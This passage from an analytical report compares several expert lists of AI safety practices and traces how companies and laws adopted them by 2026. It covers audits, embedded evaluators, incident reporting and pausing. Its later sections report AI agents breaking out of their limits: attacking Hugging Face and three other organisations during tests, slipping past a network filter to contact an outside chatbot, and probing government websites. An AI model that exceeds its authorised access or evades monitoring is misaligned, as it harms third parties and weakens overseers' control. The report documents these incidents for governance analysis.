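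In the survey columns, the 2023 figures give the share of respondents who thought labs should adopt a practice, while the 2024 figures give the lowest and highest shares, across four risks, who thought it would reduce the risk. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as endorsements, because their survey did not cover what the measures would cost.

| Item | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | *Science* paper | Singapore 2026 | Twelve ideas |
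|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Rated (98%) | Rated (70–86%) | Recommended | Research only | Absent |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Rated (98%) | Rated within risk assessment (70–86%) | Recommended | Research only | Recommended |
| Third-party audits | Rated (98%) | Rated (62–87%) | Recommended | Research only | Recommended |
| Incident reporting | Rated (96%) | Rated (70–91%) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
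| Information security | Rated (88%) | Rated (36–66%) | Recommended | Research only, within audits | Recommended |
| Safety research spending | Rated (96%) | Rated (over 50% for CBRN) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Limits on releasing weights | Rated (84%) | Rated within staged release (over 50% for CBRN) | Absent | Research only | Recommended |
| Registration or licensing of training runs | Rated (78%) | Rated (32–46%) | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
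| Pausing | Rated (92%) | Rated (51–78%) | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| Notifying governments | Rated (73%) | Absent | Recommended | Research only | Recommended, within licensing |
| Liability | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| Societal resilience | Absent | Absent | Research only | Recommended | Absent |

Several cells in the table are judgement calls. For example, the 2023 survey had six statements on information security, with support between 78% and 97%. The table uses the statement that labs' security should increase with their models' capabilities, until it is as good as an intelligence agency's.

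Limits on releasing weights were the hardest recommendation to classify. Uuk and colleagues included them as a separate measure in their early list of 37 but merged them into staged release in the final list of 27, so the results don't show how many of the 76 respondents would have supported them alone. The *Science* paper recommends that governments be ready to impose access controls on exceptionally capable systems. Such controls would presumably stop a developer from publishing the weights, but the paper doesn't discuss open models. Muehlhauser proposes controlling exports of the most capable models "to anyone", which seems to cover posting them online.

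The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, so most of its cells are marked "research only". Its resilience section also names goals for companies and governments, such as preparing for AI-assisted attacks and developing incident reporting, and it calls for more public and private investment in safety research.

Liability and resilience are missing from both surveys because the researchers asked only about things that developers can do themselves, and a developer can't write liability law or prepare hospitals for a pandemic. Those four cells therefore don't show what the respondents thought about either topic.

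### Is research on evaluation the same item as a duty to evaluate?

Bengio and colleagues recommend research into better ways to find and predict dangerous capabilities, and they want developers to be required to let auditors check for those capabilities. The Singapore Consensus recommends only the research.

A developer can meet a duty to evaluate its models without adding to the science of evaluation, for example by running a poor test and reporting the result. Research on evaluation can succeed without making any model safer if a university invents an excellent test that no company uses. The burdens also fall on different people, since a funder can pay for research, while a duty to evaluate may delay a product.

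A scientist who thinks today's tests miss too much has a strong reason to want research on better tests. The same doubt may make the scientist worry about a law that lets a company cite a passed test as proof of safety.

People who fund work on better tests usually think the tests should be run. The Singapore Consensus also treats evaluation as a central part of managing AI risk. It therefore seems fair to count "research only" as weak support for the practice, but not as a recommendation.

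Counting research in full would put five of the twelve items on all five lists: capability evaluations, audits, incident reporting, information security and safety research spending. If research didn't count at all, only incident reporting and safety research spending would be on all five.

### The items on nearly every list

Those five items and risk assessment form the common core. Risk assessment is missing only from Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, which include safety tests instead. A short list leaves out many things its author supports, and he almost certainly doesn't oppose risk assessment. He answered the 2023 survey, in which every respondent had to rate risk assessments and nobody disagreed with them.

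Incident reporting has the strongest support across the lists, although they differ on who should receive the reports. The 2023 statement names state authorities and other labs, the 2024 description names "select governments", and Muehlhauser would keep many reports within a regulator. Information security has the weakest support of the six recommendations, because most respondents in 2024 doubted that it would do much to reduce bias or threats to democracy.

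Some of these items are expensive for developers, so low financial cost does not explain why all of them recur. Among the 2023 respondents, 88% supported security that can withstand an intelligence agency and 96% supported assigning a significant fraction of the staff to safety, although both are expensive. Only 73% supported telling a government about a coming release, which costs almost nothing.

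Expense and loss of control over decisions together explain more about which recommendations recur than expense alone. A company that carries out a risk assessment, an evaluation or an audit still decides whether to release its model, unless another rule takes that decision away. One of the safety researchers who rated the early list of 37 measures thought audits were powerful only if somebody had defined acceptable risk and a model that failed could not be released. The lists agree much less about blocking the release of models that fail than about assessing them.

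Vague wording may be another reason recommendations recur, especially for research spending. The 2023 statement calls for "a significant fraction" of employees to work on safety, and the 2024 description adds computing resources. The *Science* paper recommends spending at least a third of research and development budgets on safety. Muehlhauser wants the American government to fund particular kinds of research, and the Singapore Consensus names no amount. A company with a tenth of its staff on safety might claim to satisfy the 2023 statement, but would probably be far from the *Science* target. The row shows agreement that the world should spend more on safety research, but little agreement on how much or who should pay.

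Audits retain support better when the wording is more precise. In 2024, respondents read that auditors could train the model further or have other suitable technical access, and a majority still expected audits to reduce all four risks.

The survey by Uuk and colleagues also provides some direct evidence of real agreement. Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits among their ten preferred measures, compared with the 37% expected from random picks. Respondents who approved of audits only because they seemed harmless would have had little reason to use one of their ten choices on them, so such approval is unlikely to explain the result. The choice doesn't show what respondents would give up for an audit, however. The evidence of real agreement is weaker for research spending and information security.

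### The items that divide people or appear on few lists

Registration and licensing, pausing, notifying governments, liability, and limits on model weights recur less often across the lists. Most of these measures would give outsiders a say in what an AI company builds or releases.

The table counts registration and licensing together, which makes licensing look more widely recommended than it is. Four lists recommend that developers register or report large training runs or the resulting models. Only two mention licences, and they differ on when licences should apply. Muehlhauser proposes requiring a licence to develop any of the most capable models, while Bengio and colleagues want governments to be prepared to license exceptionally capable future systems.

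Pausing is on four lists, but each describes a different way to stop:

- In the 2023 survey, a lab pauses its own work if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.
- In the 2024 survey, a third party sets the limit and the company has to halt when a model crosses it.
- In the *Science* paper, governments are ready to halt development and deployment.
- In the twelve ideas, large computing clusters have an emergency shutdown, such as a power switch that is not connected to any network.

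A lab could support the version of the recommendation in which it judges the danger itself and oppose all the others. Ratings of the version with outside limits also varied between groups. That version came first among the 37 measures on the early list, which 15 people at an AI safety conference had rated. In the main survey, which covered a broader range of specialists, only 51% thought it would protect democratic processes. The broader group may have been considering harder cases.

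In 2023, 14% of respondents disagreed with the statement against unsafe open-sourcing of model weights, one of the highest rates of disagreement among the 50 statements. In 2024, some respondents proposed restrictions on open models above certain risk thresholds, though the survey hadn't asked about them.

Only the *Science* paper and the twelve ideas include liability. Muehlhauser concentrates on clear physical or financial harm, including harm from negligent security. Bengio and colleagues propose a much broader rule that would hold developers responsible for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. This includes harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict, so a company couldn't use ignorance of its own model as a defence. Several of the 2024 respondents also asked, unprompted, for fines or vendor liability, so liability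 might have scored well if it had been on the list.

It could also hinder incident reporting, a more popular recommendation, because the reports could become evidence in lawsuits. Keeping the reports confidential, as Muehlhauser suggests, would reduce this problem only if courts couldn't obtain them.

### Late arrivals

Neither of the 2023 lists included societal resilience. Respondents to that year's survey could suggest further practices, and the closest suggestion was that labs should help the public and policymakers understand AI. The *Science* paper included resilience as a research problem in 2024, and the Singapore Consensus made it one of its four areas in 2026.

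Bengio and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on resilience. Once AI can get around defences that people have built, only defences that themselves use AI might keep up, and society could trust those only after researchers had learned how to make powerful AI safe. On this view, resilience gives researchers more time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

Two practices outside the table also spread quickly. Whistleblower protection began as one respondent's suggestion in 2023. Uuk and colleagues cite the page with that suggestion as one of two sources for their own whistleblower measure, which between 66% and 75% of their respondents called effective. It became one of their eight priorities, and the *Science* paper recommends that regulators mandate it. Another respondent in 2023 wanted labs to track and report how far their models can automate AI research. By 2026,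 the Singapore drafters were asking for ways to measure this, and the scientists who wrote about an intelligence explosion had made such reports their first request to governments.

Neither survey measured support for societal resilience or for reports on automated research, and whistleblower protection came up in the 2023 survey only in answers to its open question. A late item may therefore have as much support as an early one.

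### How many people the lists share

The table below gives a rough count of the overlap in people, based on published names. It includes respondents for the surveys, authors for the *Science* paper, and committee members, writers and contributors for the Singapore Consensus.

| Lists | People on both | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey and 2024 survey | 3 | Anthony Barrett, Iason Gabriel, Hannah Rose Kirk |
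| 2023 survey and *Science* paper | 2 | Gillian Hadfield, Stuart Russell |
| 2023 survey and Singapore 2026 | 3 | Chris Meserole, Mary Phuong, Stuart Russell |
| 2023 survey and twelve ideas | 1 | Luke Muehlhauser |
| 2024 survey and *Science* paper | 0 | |
| 2024 survey and Singapore 2026 | 6 | Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos, Madhulika Srikumar, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| *Science* paper and Singapore 2026 | 8 | Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Sören Mindermann, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

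These are minimum figures, because 18 respondents to the 2023 survey and 19 to the 2024 survey did not agree to be named. They also leave out the people who ran the surveys, such as Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 survey and answered the 2024 one.

The closest tie is between the *Science* paper and the Singapore Consensus. Seven of the fourteen members of the Consensus's 2026 steering committee signed the paper, as did Mindermann, one of the Consensus's three lead writers. Russell answered the 2023 survey, signed the *Science* paper and was a member of the steering committee. Holden Karnofsky also answered the survey, a few months after publishing his own lists for companies and governments.

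Overlap among the lists' contributors can't explain the high scores. Nine named respondents to the 2023 survey, counting Karnofsky, also contributed to another list, but at least 41 of the other 42 respondents supported third-party audits.

The two surveys overlap more in their items than in their respondents. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. It is the only source they give for three of these, two of which (safety research spending and registration of training runs) are in the comparison table. The same practices were therefore likely to appear in both surveys, whatever the respondents thought of them.

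### Why five lists are not five pieces of evidence

Lists by overlapping groups of people are likely to share mistakes, and statisticians have a standard formula for how much this reduces their value as evidence. Suppose that there are n equally reliable lists, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

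independent lists. With five lists and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten such lists would be worth about 1.8, and no number of them would be worth more than 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between these lists, so 0.5 is only an illustration. It does show why another list from the same circle adds so little, while one from people with different habits of thought can add a lot.

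The 2024 survey probably adds the most independent evidence of the five lists. It shares no named respondents with the *Science* paper and only three with the 2023 survey, and most of its respondents specialise in subjects other than AI safety. They supported audits and incident reports, as the earlier lists did, but were much less favourable towards registration, which those lists also endorsed. This difference suggests that the respondents weren't simply repeating earlier recommendations.

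Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, are further from this circle, and neither is among the published names on the five lists. But they support two items from the common core, audits and reporting by companies, and the measures they oppose are among those where the five lists are also weakest. Their main aim for AI policy, resilience, appears on only two of the five lists, while pausing appears on four. However, supporters of resilience disagree with each other about far more than supporters of pausing do, so resilience may have broader support than the table suggests.

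## Which agreed practices companies and laws have adopted

By December 2026, companies and governments had acted on several items that recur across the lists. Their actions range from promises on company websites to laws with fines, but neither proves that a company carries out the practice. This section covers five items: risk assessments with capability evaluations, third-party audits, incident reporting, pausing, and precautions for models that a company uses only internally.

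A rule that resembles an item on a list didn't necessarily come from the list. Developers were already assessing risks and testing for dangerous capabilities when GovAI ran its survey in 2023. Sources that explain why a company acted usually cite a law, a rival's promise or an incident. For example, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed its bill.

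### Risk assessments and capability evaluations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that explain how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

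*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments in 12 company frameworks. It lists six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that made the Seoul promise but had published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from a proposal to adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Many of the criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey, so the scoring is one documented use of a consensus list. They scored each framework against each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". They gave more weight to criteria they thought more important, and weighted four areas equally.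 Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
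| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The standard is deliberately ambitious, and a young industry is unlikely to score close to 100%, so comparing companies with each other is more informative. A company that copied the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

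The exact ranking is less reliable. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Several frameworks are weak on practices that the surveyed experts supported strongly. All but one of the 2023 respondents favoured dangerous capability evaluations, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on how often the company will run them. Naver promises an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, so a schedule is possible. Many companies also set their thresholds at "meaningful uplift" or something similar without defining "meaningful". OpenAI defines severe harm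 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither it nor any other company specifies what probability of such harm it would accept.

The European Union and California have turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

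Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation in California. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to evaluate "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to evaluate every three months. The EU code reduces this problem by setting criteria for the framework's content.

Some evidence suggests that companies act on their evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported applying stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help someone make biological weapons. But xAI appears to have broken a promise. Its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability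 thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, and the final version, from August 2025, left them out.

### Audits in law and in the White House accord

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The requirement, set out in SB 315, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the audits start on 1 January 2028. Developers must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* adds that auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation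 and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is partly valid, because auditors of AI companies lack the settled standards that accountants have. But the auditors check whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a company can make their task less subjective by writing precise commitments. If the framework contains few commitments, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Illinois limits this problem by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and third-party evaluations. Even so, the *Science* paper's proposal for on-site access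 from the start of development is much more demanding.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
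- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" but which has no formal enforcement mechanism. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

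Some outside reviews predate both the law and the accord. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of models automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise that part in line with an updated version of the review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such reviews are better evidence of adoption than a framework, although the companies took part voluntarily.

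### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. They could watch a model's training and question staff, whereas ordinary outside testers mostly see finished models.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on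 independent evaluators* that a METR team had also begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. That arrangement is closer to what the experts who favoured third-party audits probably had in mind.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are fairly narrow:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control.
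- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work more like a research collaboration than an audit.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If an employee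 whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues.

Control over publication may matter more than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval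 over whole reports. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers will therefore be able to judge how much its conclusions cover.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

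### Incident reporting

California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents to the state. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its law also takes effect in January 2027, but National Law Review dates the reporting duty to January 2028. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

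The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

Reporting deadlines can't do much good unless companies detect incidents promptly. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done so. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer identifies an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report late.

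Anthropic's case took longer to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April.

The public eventually learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI published an account and two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it. Others could therefore learn from the failure, but much of what became public depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

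On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called one of "80 known incidents". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on a rule specific to AI. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand such incidents, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. If Bonta wins, general law may be a stronger incentive than the reporting rules.

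### Pausing

Pausing had 92% support in the 2023 survey, but companies' promises to pause have been weak. Stelling and colleagues scored no framework above 50% on its commitment to pause if safeguards prove inadequate. Meta promised to stop development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models, but also allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without equivalent ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Participants in GovAI's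 2023 workshop had already named competition as an obstacle.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

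OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

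These events show that a leading developer can stop valuable work for weeks. They are weaker evidence that companies follow a rule on pausing, because both companies stopped after something had gone wrong and decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. Uuk and colleagues tested a version in which an outside limit forces a company to halt, and no such limit exists yet.

OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level of risk. On 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model, reserving the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The release was reasonable if the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI judged that itself. A third party with the power to stop the release might have reached a different conclusion.

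### Internal deployment

The 2023 statement that labs should assess a model's risks before using it internally was one of the less popular, with 78% support. Respondents may have thought a model could do little harm while only its developer had access to it.

That assumption became hard to defend once developers gave models tools and let them act for long periods without supervision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a security test, and the agent that contacted an outside chatbot was still in training, so both cases reached other people's computers before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the most severe risks may arise inside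 a company, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal this.

The 2023 statement would not have fully covered these cases either, because it concerned internal use, whereas the July and September incidents happened during testing and training. A company could have assessed the risks before giving the model to its programmers and still have run an insecure test a week earlier. Some precautions must therefore apply to the test environment itself: secure isolation, continuous monitoring and tight limits on access, which the 2026 Singapore report on agents also recommends. Bonta's lawsuit, which concerns the same precautions, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable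 testing environment", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Lawmakers had begun to address internal use before the attack. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover it, and the Illinois law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. METR also studied agents inside four companies months before July. The incidents then made internal use an urgent subject for the companies. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, and the accord's first layer of controls applies during training as well as after release. Its signatories are due to announce a process by 31 December for controls that keep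 models from accessing outside systems "in unexpected ways".
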